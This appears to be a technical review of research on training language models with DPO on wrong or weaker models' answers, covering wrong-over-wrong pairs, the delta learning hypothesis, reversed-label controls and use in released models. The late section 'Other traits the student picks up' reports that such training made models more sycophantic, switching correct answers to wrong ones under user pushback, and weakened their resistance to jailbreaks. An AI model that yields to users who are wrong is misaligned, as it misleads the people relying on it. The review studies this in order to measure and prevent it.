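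Four data points can't support much extrapolation, but the result suggests that some of the benefit may come from DPO training in general and have little to do with which answer is less wrong. A run with random labels would have tested this directly, but the study compares only rankings that were meant to be correct.

### Comparison with pairs that include a correct answer

Yao and colleagues also trained on right-over-wrong pairs, and on an even mixture of both kinds. They left out biographies, which have no definite correct answer. The table gives accuracies. GPT-4o's scores and the 10% filter supplied the labels for the wrong-over-wrong pairs.

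| Training pairs | Knowledge Crosswords | Commonsense questions | Shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.555 | 0.669 | 0.142 |
| Student's answers, wrong-over-wrong | 0.584 | 0.681 | 0.292 |
| Student's answers, mixture | 0.665 | 0.687 | 0.137 |
| Student's answers, right-over-wrong | 0.805 | 0.692 | 0.153 |
| Three models' answers, wrong-over-wrong | 0.565 | 0.677 | 0.303 |
| Three models' answers, mixture | 0.711 | 0.655 | 0.308 |
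| Three models' answers, right-over-wrong | 0.787 | 0.711 | 0.268 |

On Knowledge Crosswords, training on right-over-wrong pairs raised accuracy by 23 to 25 points, while the best wrong-over-wrong run raised it by 7. A developer with an answer key for a task like this would give up most of the available improvement by training only on wrong-over-wrong pairs.

On shortest paths, wrong-over-wrong pairs did at least as well as right-over-wrong pairs. One likely reason is that the student, which was right only 14% of the time, supplied correct answers mainly to the easier questions. Adding correct answers from the stronger models raised the result for right-over-wrong pairs from 0.153 to 0.268.

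That explanation doesn't account for the mixture of the student's own answers, which scored 0.137. Half of those pairs were wrong-over-wrong, yet the mixture showed none of the large gain from wrong-over-wrong pairs. With 38 test questions and one seed, some of the differences in this column are probably due to chance.

Yao and colleagues recommend using the two kinds of pair together, partly because a mixture gave the largest average reduction in calibration error, 0.107. That average may contain a mistake, because the mixture's shortest-path results are identical, to three decimal places on all three measures, to those of a run that used only wrong-over-wrong pairs.

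### How wrong answers could lead to right ones

Raising the probability of a wrong answer doesn't obviously help the right one. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.10, a less wrong answer 0.50 and a more wrong answer 0.40.

A model calculates such probabilities from raw scores called logits, and adding 1 to a logit multiplies that answer's weight by $e \approx 2.718$ before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Let training on the wrong-over-wrong pair raise the less wrong answer's logit by 1 and lower the more wrong answer's by 1. The probability of the right answer becomes

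$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.50\,e + 0.40/e} \approx 0.06.$$

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Less wrong | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| More wrong | 0.40 | 0.09 |

DPO has made the less wrong answer more likely relative to the more wrong one, as intended, but the student is now less likely to be right. This result depends partly on the starting probabilities. If the less wrong answer had started at 0.20 and the more wrong one at 0.70, the probability of the right answer would have risen slightly, to 0.11. With enough training on the pair, it would still fall, because the less wrong answer would eventually take nearly all the probability.

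The test questions were new to the student, so its gains on them must come from learning that carries over between questions, not from learning which of two wrong answers to prefer on a particular question. This carry-over is possible because the same parameters produce every answer.

The example also treats each answer as a single unit, but a model writes an answer piece by piece, and a wrong answer can share pieces with the right one. In one shortest-path problem that Yao and colleagues print, the best route from node 0 to node 4 is 0→3→4, with length 4. A less wrong route is 0→3→2→4, with length 5, and a more wrong one is 0→2→3→4, with length 6. The less wrong route and the best route both start by going to node 3.

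Suppose the student again starts with probabilities of 0.10 for the best route, 0.50 for the less wrong one and 0.40 for the more wrong one. It then goes to node 3 first with probability 0.60, and from there straight to node 4 with probability 1/6, since $0.60 \times 1/6 = 0.10$. Preferring the less wrong route to the more wrong one mainly teaches the student to go to node 3 first, because the two routes split at that step. It also makes going straight on to node 4 less likely, but this effect is only about a sixth as strong.

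If each of these two choices has its own logit, training that separates the pair as far as in the first example raises the probability of going to node 3 first from 0.60 to about 0.91 and lowers the probability of then going straight to node 4 from 0.17 to about 0.13. The probability of the best route therefore rises slightly, to about $0.91 \times 0.13 \approx 0.12$, instead of falling by almost half. A student that learns to try the lower-weight first step could make the same gain on networks it has never seen.

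Yao and colleagues offer a similar but more general explanation, which is that as the student moves towards less wrong answers, some answers that were nearly correct become fully correct. This requires wrong answers to contain good steps. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using SFT. Small models were trained on worked solutions from the larger Gemma-2-27B, and the paper compared training on solutions that reached the right final answer with training on ones that didn't.

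Gemma-2-2B reached 40% accuracy on the word problems in GSM8K after training only on a larger model's solutions with wrong final answers. Training on correct solutions from the same larger model gave 38%, and training on correct solutions written by people gave 29%. But on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, training on wrong solutions gave 16%, compared with 36% for correct ones.

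Chandra and colleagues then checked some solutions by hand and found that six of ten with wrong final answers contained only minor problems, while four of ten with right final answers had fundamentally flawed reasoning. They also had the larger model write solutions that were flawed throughout, with invented formulas. Gemma-2-2B scored 8% on MATH after training on these, compared with 19% after training on ordinary wrong solutions and 12% before training, without worked examples in its prompt. The gain from ordinary wrong solutions evidently came from the sound reasoning in them.

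Some of this improvement may have little to do with reasoning. The students were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised Gemma-2-2B from 12% to 17% on MATH, and training could also teach such a model how to set out an answer. The same may be true of Yao and colleagues' results, because the Llama-3-8B checkpoint they list is also a base model.

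Unlike SFT, DPO also lowers the probability of a rejected answer, including its good steps. Where both answers contain the same step at the same point, the increase from the chosen answer and the decrease from the rejected one largely cancel. The student should therefore gain only if the chosen answer has more good steps than the rejected one, or better ones, so the ranking ought to matter.

Reinforcement learning provides related evidence. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) describes a method that rewards individual steps of a solution. Rewards from incorrect solutions alone were enough to improve the model. These rewards worked better than rewards from correct solutions alone on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition where the starting model solved 22.5% of the problems, but worse on the 2024 AIME, where the starting model solved more.

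### Testing every combination of right and wrong

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with newer models in *Decomposing the Delta*. Their student was Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model that already averaged about 71.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks. The answers came from the smaller Nemotron-4B, which averaged nearly the same, about 70.5%. They built four training sets from the same 3,500 mathematics problems, one for each combination of a correct or incorrect chosen answer with a correct or incorrect rejected one.

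All four types of preference pair improved the student's average score in mathematics. Right-over-wrong pairs raised it the most, to 73.0%, and wrong-over-wrong pairs the least, to 71.9%. Pairs of two correct answers fell between these, and so, surprisingly, did reversed pairs, in which the chosen answer was incorrect and the rejected one correct.

The scores on science questions were even closer together, at 57.26% for right-over-wrong pairs, 57.09% for wrong-over-wrong pairs, 56.72% for pairs of two correct answers and 56.63% for reversed pairs. The untrained student averaged about 56.65% on the two science benchmarks, so training on reversed pairs gave no gain there.

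In mathematics, a much stronger student also improved after training on wrong answers only, but this result supports Yao and colleagues less than it first appears to. Lee and colleagues used correctness to decide which answer was chosen and which was rejected. Two incorrect answers tie on that criterion, and the paper describes no other way of ranking them, so the order within these pairs appears to have been arbitrary.

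DPO has nothing systematic to learn from an arbitrary order. Let $m$ be the margin between two answers, as defined in the DPO loss. If either answer is equally likely to be labelled as chosen, the expected loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. The student starts at that point, so on average the labels give it no reason to move. It can memorise the order in particular pairs, but this should not help with new problems.

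If the wrong-over-wrong gain of 0.8 points is real, ranking did not cause it, because arbitrarily ordered and reversed pairs also appeared to help. The four-way test doesn't establish Lee and colleagues' conclusion that much of what the student learns comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. Arbitrarily ordered pairs have no average gap in reasoning quality, and in reversed pairs the better reasoning was probably more often in the rejected answer.

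Chance is a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. Judging by the sizes of the seven benchmarks, the sampling error could be as high as 0.7 points for one model's average and about 1 point for the difference between two models. The four gains range from 0.8 to 1.9 points. Lee and colleagues also kept the best-performing checkpoint (saved version of the model) from each training run. If they chose it using the same benchmarks, that selection would raise all four scores above the untrained model's even if training had no real effect.

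The four-way test therefore neither confirms nor refutes the claim that students learn from ranked wrong answers. It makes a control with shuffled labels more important, because it shows that a student can appear to improve even when the labels are uninformative or favour the worse answer. For Yao and colleagues' experiment, the control would be to train on the same 4,000 pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped at random. If accuracy on shortest paths still rose well above 0.142, the ranking could not be the main cause.

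## Pairing a weak model's answers with a weaker model's

Ranking wrong answers requires a judgement on every pair. Geng and colleagues instead rely only on one model being generally better than another. They use every answer from the better model as a chosen answer and every answer from the worse model as a rejected one. The method needs no judge or answer key, and both models can be weaker than the student.

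Geng and colleagues call the quality gap the delta, and their delta learning hypothesis is that this gap can be enough to improve a student. They also trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed, a control that Yao and colleagues' study lacks.

### The procedure

1. The developer collects prompts. Geng and colleagues took 264,806 from the Tülu 3 preference dataset.
2. The developer picks two models of different sizes from the same family, such as Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which have about 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters.
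3. Each model answers every prompt once.
4. The larger model's answer becomes the chosen one and the smaller model's answer the rejected one.
5. The student trains on the pairs with DPO. Geng and colleagues used a common variant that divides each answer's change in log-probability by the answer's length.

Using a 3B model for the chosen answers cut the computation for generating data to about 6% of what the original Tülu 3 recipe used. It also removed the cost of scoring with GPT-4o.

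Model size is a noisy preference label because the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o label the Qwen pairs, and its labels matched the size labels on 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average benchmark score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size labels, so paying for a judge brought no measurable benefit.

### The hypothesis and its two conditions

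Let $\mu(x, y)$ be the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, by whatever standard the developer cares about. The hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x, y_w) > \mu(x, y_l)$, that meet two conditions:

1. The chosen answer is no better than what the student can already produce, so imitating it through SFT hurts the student or at best doesn't help.
2. DPO on the pair makes the student better than the chosen answer.

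This claim is modest because it requires only that some such pairs exist. A few successes can therefore confirm it, but no number of failures can refute it. The hypothesis also doesn't specify which pairs will work, which a developer needs to know.

Geng and colleagues got the idea from a pilot study. They kept only the UltraFeedback answers from models that people rated clearly lower than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained that model on them. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 59.0. However, GPT-4 had ranked these answers, so the pilot supports training on weak answers but doesn't show that it works without a judge.

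### Experiments with reversed labels

The simplest test used the number of bold section headings in an answer, which a program can count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings when the prompt asked for bold sections. Geng and colleagues had the same model write answers with exactly two, three or nine sections, then trained it on those answers.

| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Sections written afterwards |
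|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 sections | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 sections | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate three-section answers reduced the number of sections it wrote, as expected, because it usually writes more than three. Training it to prefer three-section answers to two-section ones raised the number to 81.1. Reversing the preference labels lowered the number, and using pairs with equal numbers of sections barely changed it, so the direction of the preference caused the change.

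The result also shows that this kind of training can overshoot. In one example, the trained model put nearly every word in bold, which counts as an improvement under the experiment's definition of quality, but nobody would want to read it. The model had learned from the pairs that more sections were better, but not that it should stop at three.

A calculation shows why DPO can overshoot in this way. Suppose that one source writes all the chosen answers, with probabilities $p_C(y \mid x)$, and another writes all the rejected ones, with probabilities $p_R(y \mid x)$. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* points out that the reward that best explains the labels is then $\log(p_C/p_R)$. Setting this equal to DPO's implied reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, gives the student that standard DPO would reach with unlimited data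 and training:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the two sources differ in only one habit, which appears in 20% of chosen answers and 10% of rejected ones. The odds of the habit are 0.25 in chosen answers and 0.111 in rejected ones, a ratio of 2.25. If the student starts with the habit in 30% of its answers and $\beta = 1$, training raises the odds from 0.429 to $0.429 \times 2.25 = 0.964$, or a rate of 49%. The student already had the habit more often than either source, and training moves it further from both. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise by a factor of $2.25^{10}$, or about 3,300, and the habit appears in almost every answer.

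Real training stops long before this point, but it moves the model in the same direction. Overshooting is harmless for a quality such as getting the right final answer, but it is a problem for qualities that are good only in moderation, such as length, detail or caution.

The second experiment tested general ability. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the same 50,000 prompts. Geng and colleagues then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers over the 3B model's. Because the chosen answers came from the 8B model itself, they could not be better than what it already produced.

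| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

The 0.4-point gain is small. Judging by the benchmark sizes, each average has a sampling error of about half a point, though comparing models on the same questions reduces the error in the difference. The 1.1-point gap between the normal and reversed labels is better evidence that the ranking mattered. Scores also rose on seven of the eight benchmarks.

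### Matching the Tülu 3 preference data

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had been through supervised fine-tuning but not yet DPO. Geng and colleagues trained it on three sets of weak pairs and compared the results with the official model, which was trained on strong models' answers and GPT-4o's scores.

| Training data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | 57.2 |
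| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs matched the expensive data. Their 0.4-point lead means little, because the 63.4 was the best of five random seeds and the Tülu 3 developers also picked their best seed. The same Qwen pairs raised another student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, while that model's own preference data raised it to 54.8.

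This is impressive for a method that needs so few resources. However, only the smaller Llama experiment included the reversed-label control, so the evidence that the ranking caused the gains is weaker here.

### How weak the chosen answers were

Geng and colleagues describe their chosen answers as coming from models near or below the student's ability. That is fair on average, since Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.5 and the student 57.2, but the gap between the two models varies widely from task to task.

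| Benchmark | Student before | Qwen 2.5 3B | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 12.2 | 17.8 | 36.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 57.2 | 57.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.6 | 15.7 | 31.7 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 61.2 | 31.5 | 62.0 |

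On MATH, the supposedly weak model scores twice as high as the student, so the 11-point gain on that benchmark is not evidence that a student can learn from answers worse than its own.

Qwen 2.5 3B beats the student on seven of the 11 benchmarks, so the chosen answers on those tasks were probably better than the student's own. Those seven benchmarks account for about 85% of the total gain. The student improved by an average of 8.1 points on them, compared with 2.6 on the four where Qwen is weaker.

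The word problems in GSM8K are a fairer test because two of the three models that wrote the chosen answers were no better than the student, which scored 76.0 before training.

| Pairs | Chosen model's score | Rejected model's score | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 77.7 | 66.2 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.7 | 44.4 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 | 39.2 | 79.8 |

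Geng and colleagues highlight the Llama pairs, which raised the student's score by 5.5 points although the chosen model was slightly worse than the student. The last row is arguably more striking, because Qwen 2.5 1.5B was about 10 points worse than the student, yet its answers helped the student gain 3.8 points. The test has about 1,300 questions, so either gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

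These results meet both conditions of the hypothesis much more convincingly than the overall average does. The overall gains to expect are probably modest, since the 1.5B pairs raised that average by only 2.1 points.

### A theorem for a simpler case

Geng and colleagues also proved that a gap between two weak teachers can improve a stronger student in logistic regression, a simple method for yes-or-no classification. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers from a standard normal distribution. A unit vector $\theta^*$ determines the correct answer, which is 1 if $\langle \theta^*, x \rangle \geq 0$ and 0 otherwise.

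Every model is also a vector, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of that angle, the accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$. For example, a student with $\alpha_0 = 0.8$ is 79.5% accurate. Its two teachers are both well below that. The better one has $\alpha_c = 0.5$ and is 66.7% accurate, and the worse one has $\alpha_r = 0.3$ and is 59.7% accurate.

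Training raises the log-probability of the better teacher's answer and lowers that of the worse teacher's. On average, this moves the student in the direction $v = \theta_c - \theta_r$, where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the teachers' vectors scaled to length 1. The student improves at first if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle > 0.$$

Here $e_0$ is the student's error, the part of its scaled vector at right angles to $\theta^*$, and $e_\Delta$ is the better teacher's error minus the worse teacher's. The first term is the useful signal from the gap, which in this example is

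$$(0.5 - 0.3)(1 - 0.8^2) = 0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072.$$

The second term is noise, and it harms the student when the better teacher shares the student's errors more than the worse teacher does, because training then reinforces those errors. The student improves here only if $0.8\,\langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle$ is below 0.072.

In high dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles to each other, so the noise is usually small. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, the noise in this example has a standard deviation of about $0.62/\sqrt{d-1}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 101 dimensions that is 0.062, and about one pair of teachers in eight would make the student worse. With 1,001 dimensions it is 0.020, and almost no pairs would make the student worse.

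However, the guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If all the errors in the example are at right angles to one another, stopping training at the best point raises the student's cosine from 0.800 to 0.802, which adds about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Training for too long turns the student towards $v$, whose accuracy is only 55%.

Teachers that make the same mistakes would do much better, because shared errors cancel in the subtraction. If both teachers' errors pointed the same way, at right angles to the student's, $v$ would have a cosine of 0.92 with $\theta^*$, and long training would take the student to about 87%. Pairing models from one family makes size a usable label, and shared errors may be another reason to do it.

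The theorem's assumptions limit what it can explain about language models:

- There are only two possible answers, so two different answers can't both be wrong. The student learns only where the teachers disagree. With perpendicular errors, that is 45% of inputs in the example, and the better teacher is right on about 58% of them. The theorem is therefore about noisy right-over-wrong pairs and doesn't cover wrong-over-wrong ones.
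- The loss is simpler than DPO's. It has no reference model and no weight that shrinks once the student ranks a pair correctly.
- The claim that most pairs of teachers work assumes that their errors are unrelated to the student's. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they probably share many errors.

The theorem shows that a worse teacher can point a better student in the right direction, which makes the hypothesis more plausible. It doesn't predict gains as large as those on the benchmarks.

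### Reasoning models

Lee and colleagues tested the method on Nemotron-8B, the reasoning model from their four-way test of right and wrong answers. The chosen solutions came from s1-7B and the rejected ones from s1-3B. For comparison, they used an answer key to build pairs from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, with a right solution as the chosen one and a wrong solution as the rejected one.

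s1-7B, which wrote the chosen answers, is weaker than the student overall. It averages 51.4% on the seven mathematics benchmarks, against the student's 71.1%, and scores 18.5% on the 2024 AIME competition, against 61.0%. It beats the student only on GSM8K, by 91.5% to 87.6%.

SFT on s1-7B's solutions made the student worse, while SFT on DeepSeek-R1's made it better. DPO improved the student by similar amounts with either set of pairs. This suggests that a developer without an answer key could do about as well as one with a key and a far stronger model.

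There are two reasons for caution. First, Lee and colleagues selected training problems that DeepSeek-R1 had answered both correctly and incorrectly. This selection requires an answer key and probably removed problems that were far too easy or too hard. Second, reversed pairs appeared to help the same student in their other experiment, so without a run that prefers s1-3B's answers to s1-7B's, it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the ranking.

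### Use in released models

Developers have used this method to train released models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes 200,000 pairs for training the open Olmo 3 Think models, which write out long reasoning before answering. Qwen3-32B generated the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. The report cites SmolLM3, an earlier open model, as a precedent for pairing models of different reasoning ability.

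The Olmo developers usually have a judge rank answers from many models, but the full reasoning was public for only a few reasoning models. Further SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers made the student worse, so they used those answers as the chosen half of preference pairs instead.

| Benchmark | 7B before DPO | 7B after | 32B before DPO | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
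| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 |

Across all 17 reported scores, both models gained about 2 points on average. The programming gains and the 32B model's loss on IFEval are far larger than the variation the developers measured between repeated evaluations. Later reinforcement learning more than made up for the losses on IFEval, and the developers found the reinforcement learning worked better after DPO than directly after SFT.

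Olmo 3 is evidence that a model can learn from the gap between chosen and rejected answers, but not that it can learn from weak answers, because the chosen answers came from Qwen3-32B, which scores 90.2 on LiveCodeBench, well above either student. SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers still failed, so a chosen answer can be useless for SFT, as the hypothesis requires, without being worse than the student's own.

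The non-reasoning version, Olmo 3 Instruct, used 125,000 pairs of this kind and 125,000 that GPT-4.1 had judged. According to *Olmo 3*, the two sources improved the model in complementary ways.

At least one later model, Instella-MoE, reused the Think pairs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that DPO on these pairs at first made the model less accurate. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts, and it had a mechanism to spread the work evenly among them.

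During DPO, that mechanism changed the top expert for 54% of tokens. Switching it off cut the figure to 5%, and DPO then improved helpfulness while preserving reasoning ability. The training setup, not the pairs, evidently caused the problem, but preserving reasoning ability is a weaker result than the gains in Olmo 3.

### Other traits the student picks up

Always preferring the larger model's answer treats every systematic difference between the two models as an improvement, including unwanted ones. Larger models, for example, are often more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* measured this by telling models that their correct answers to factual questions were wrong and counting how often they switched to a wrong answer. Qwen3-32B switched 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

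DPO raised this rate in the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model from 12% to 32%. Training only on the size-labelled pairs raised it to 35%, while training only on the judged pairs produced less than half the full dataset's increase. Reversing the size labels lowered the rate to 0.6%. As with the bold headings, the student followed the direction of the difference under both the original and reversed labels.

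The researchers then trained 15 students on pairs from different combinations of two models. The log ratio of the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. On the Tülu 3 prompts, pairs labelled by model size more than doubled the rate, whereas the official DPO stage had slightly lowered it.

Inspecting the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and none shows a model giving in to a user who is wrong. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect, because the signal was spread across the whole dataset. Testing both models for unwanted traits before pairing them is a better precaution.

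Geng and colleagues saw a similar effect on safety. Training on their best pairs lowered the student's average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 90.1 to 74.7. They suspect this happened because Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model.

That can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.2 3B is harder to jailbreak than the 1B model, yet pairs made from their answers lowered the student's jailbreak resistance score too, to 82.0. The official Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. All these datasets use the same prompts, so the prompts are probably part of the cause.

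### When a single pair of models fails

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) present the most serious challenge to the method in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a preference dataset in which a judge had ranked many models' answers, and replaced those answers with ones from Qwen3-4B (chosen) and Qwen3-0.6B (rejected). The table shows the change in six student models' average scores over seven benchmarks.

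| Student | Many models and a judge | Qwen3-4B over 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +3.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Aya-23-8B | +1.8 | +0.8 |

The judged data gave better results every time, and the data from the single pair of models made three students worse. Four other pairings from the Qwen, OLMo 2 and Gemma families did little better. OLMo2-1B-SFT, the student the dataset was originally made for, gained 4.8 points on four benchmarks from the judged data and lost an average of 0.1 points across the five pairings.

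Curci and colleagues blame superficial habits that reveal which model wrote an answer. Suppose the chosen model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its answers, and the rejected model in a share $p_r$. Guessing the label from that feature alone then has an accuracy of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, bullet points alone predict which answer is labelled as chosen 75% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the new pairs follow the same pattern. When many models write the answers, a model that often uses bullet points has its answers chosen in some pairs and rejected in others, so bullet points predict the label less well.

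The clues were strong in practice. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer in 82% of pairs. A classifier that saw only formatting separated chosen from rejected GSM8K answers well for an OLMo 2 pairing and perfectly for a second pairing, which the researchers picked as an extreme case. Students trained on single-pair data learned to rank their training pairs much more accurately than students trained on judged data, but they improved less on the benchmarks.

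This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' results, particularly for OLMo 2, where their pairs matched the judged data on the 7B student. No single difference between the studies clearly explains the conflict. Curci and colleagues used smaller or older students and didn't test Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B. In the dataset built from that pairing, the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average, so the student could not simply learn to write more.

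Tuning may also have contributed. Curci and colleagues chose their settings on separate benchmarks or separate parts of the reported ones, and trained for a fixed 1,000 steps. Geng and colleagues tried several dataset sizes and appear to have chosen the best model using the reported benchmarks. Choosing a model this way could inflate its score somewhat, but is very unlikely to account for all 6 points that Tülu-3-8B-SFT gained.

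Curci and colleagues could not remove the stylistic clues directly, so they tested their explanation by adding more models. They sorted nine models into three tiers and drew each pair's chosen answer from a higher tier than its rejected one, still without a judge. Compared with the average single pairing, this raised the gain from 0.6 to 1.5 points for Qwen2-1.5B, from 0.8 to 2.0 for Gemma2-2B and from 0.2 to 0.5 for Qwen1.5-4B. Mistral-7B's average didn't improve. All four students gained more in following precise instructions, but their averages stayed well below those from training on the judged data.

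When the models come from several families, a developer can no longer use model size to decide which answer to prefer. Gemma2-2B, for instance, outperforms Qwen1.5-4B, which has twice as many parameters. Curci and colleagues ranked their nine models by benchmark scores instead. A developer who does the same doesn't need answers to the training prompts, but does need a task of the same kind with known answers.

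## What DPO learns from two nearly identical answers

The stylistic clues that Curci and colleagues found can't reveal the label if both answers in a pair have the same style. The surest way to match the style is to make the answers nearly identical, so that they differ only in the part that matters. A reviser can correct the error in a flawed answer and leave the rest unchanged, or a program can add an error to a good answer, for instance by changing a digit.

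When the two answers are nearly identical, the training signal is precise, but training can also lower the probability of the good answer. Both effects follow from how the DPO loss adds up token log-probabilities.

### Where the signal falls

For token $t$ of an answer $y$, let

$$d_t(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^t \mid x, y^{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^t \mid x, y^{<t})}$$

be the change in the token's log-probability since training began, where $y^{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. Adding up these changes gives $\Delta(y)$, the change for the whole answer. Suppose the two answers first differ at token $m$. Before that point, both have the same token after the same text, so $d_t(y_w) = d_t(y_l)$ and the terms cancel:

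$$\beta\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big] = \beta\Big[\sum_{t \geq m} d_t(y_w) - \sum_{t \geq m} d_t(y_l)\Big]$$

The terms for the shared opening are equal whatever the model's parameters are, so they and their gradients cancel exactly throughout training. The loss therefore has no direct effect on the opening's probability, although parameter updates can still change it.

In an example problem, a shop sells 48 bikes in April and half as many in May. The chosen answer contains "48 / 2 = 24" and the rejected one contains "48 / 2 = 27". We assume each number is a single token.

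| Tokens | Text before them in the two answers | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 48, /, 2, = | Identical | Cancel exactly |
| 24 or 27 | Identical | Training raises 24 and lowers 27 |
| Any words that follow | Differs by one number | Do not cancel exactly |

If the answers end at the number, only the odds of 24 against 27 matter. Suppose the student initially gives 24 a probability of 0.60 and 27 a probability of 0.20, and training changes these to 0.90 and 0.02. The odds rise from 3 to 45, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is $0.1 \times \log 15 \approx 0.27$, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.567 entirely because of one token. In a model that splits numbers into digits, the shared 2 would cancel as well, leaving only the odds of 4 against 7.

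*Marco-o1 v2* (2025), which trains reasoning models on answers that branch from a common opening, masks the shared tokens so that they don't affect the gradient. Masking makes no difference in standard DPO, where the shared terms cancel anyway. It matters in variants that divide each answer's log-probability by its length, like the one Geng and colleagues used, because the shared terms cancel only if both answers are equally long. If the rejected answer is longer, training without the mask raises the probability of the shared opening.

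### How correct text after an edit loses probability

The words after the edit are harder to deal with because the rejected answer may continue correctly after its one mistake, and DPO lowers the probability of that correct text along with the mistake. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) describes this problem in programming, where a right and a wrong program may differ in only one expression. Most of the code after the error is fine but is penalised anyway, so it takes a lot of data to compensate.

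Pal and colleagues argued in *Smaug* (2024) that when the two answers share words, the upward push on those words from the chosen answer often doesn't balance the downward push from the rejected one. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues worked through the argument one token at a time in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024).

Training pushes a token's logit in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so the least likely tokens get the largest push. Suppose both answers continue with the word "bikes", which has a probability of 0.95 after the correct number and 0.85 after the wrong one. The upward push from the chosen answer is 0.05 and the downward push from the rejected answer is 0.15. If the same parameters control both predictions, the net push is −0.10, and "bikes" becomes less likely even in the chosen answer.

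The result is a race between the edited token and the text after it. In Yuan and colleagues' simplified model, one small training step has these effects on the chosen answer's log-probability, apart from a common factor for the step size:

- Tokens before the edit don't change.
- The edited token gains $1 - \pi(24) + \pi(27)$. At the starting probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20, that is 0.60.
- Each later token loses a little. With the numbers for "bikes", and only one alternative word, the loss is $0.05 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.01$.

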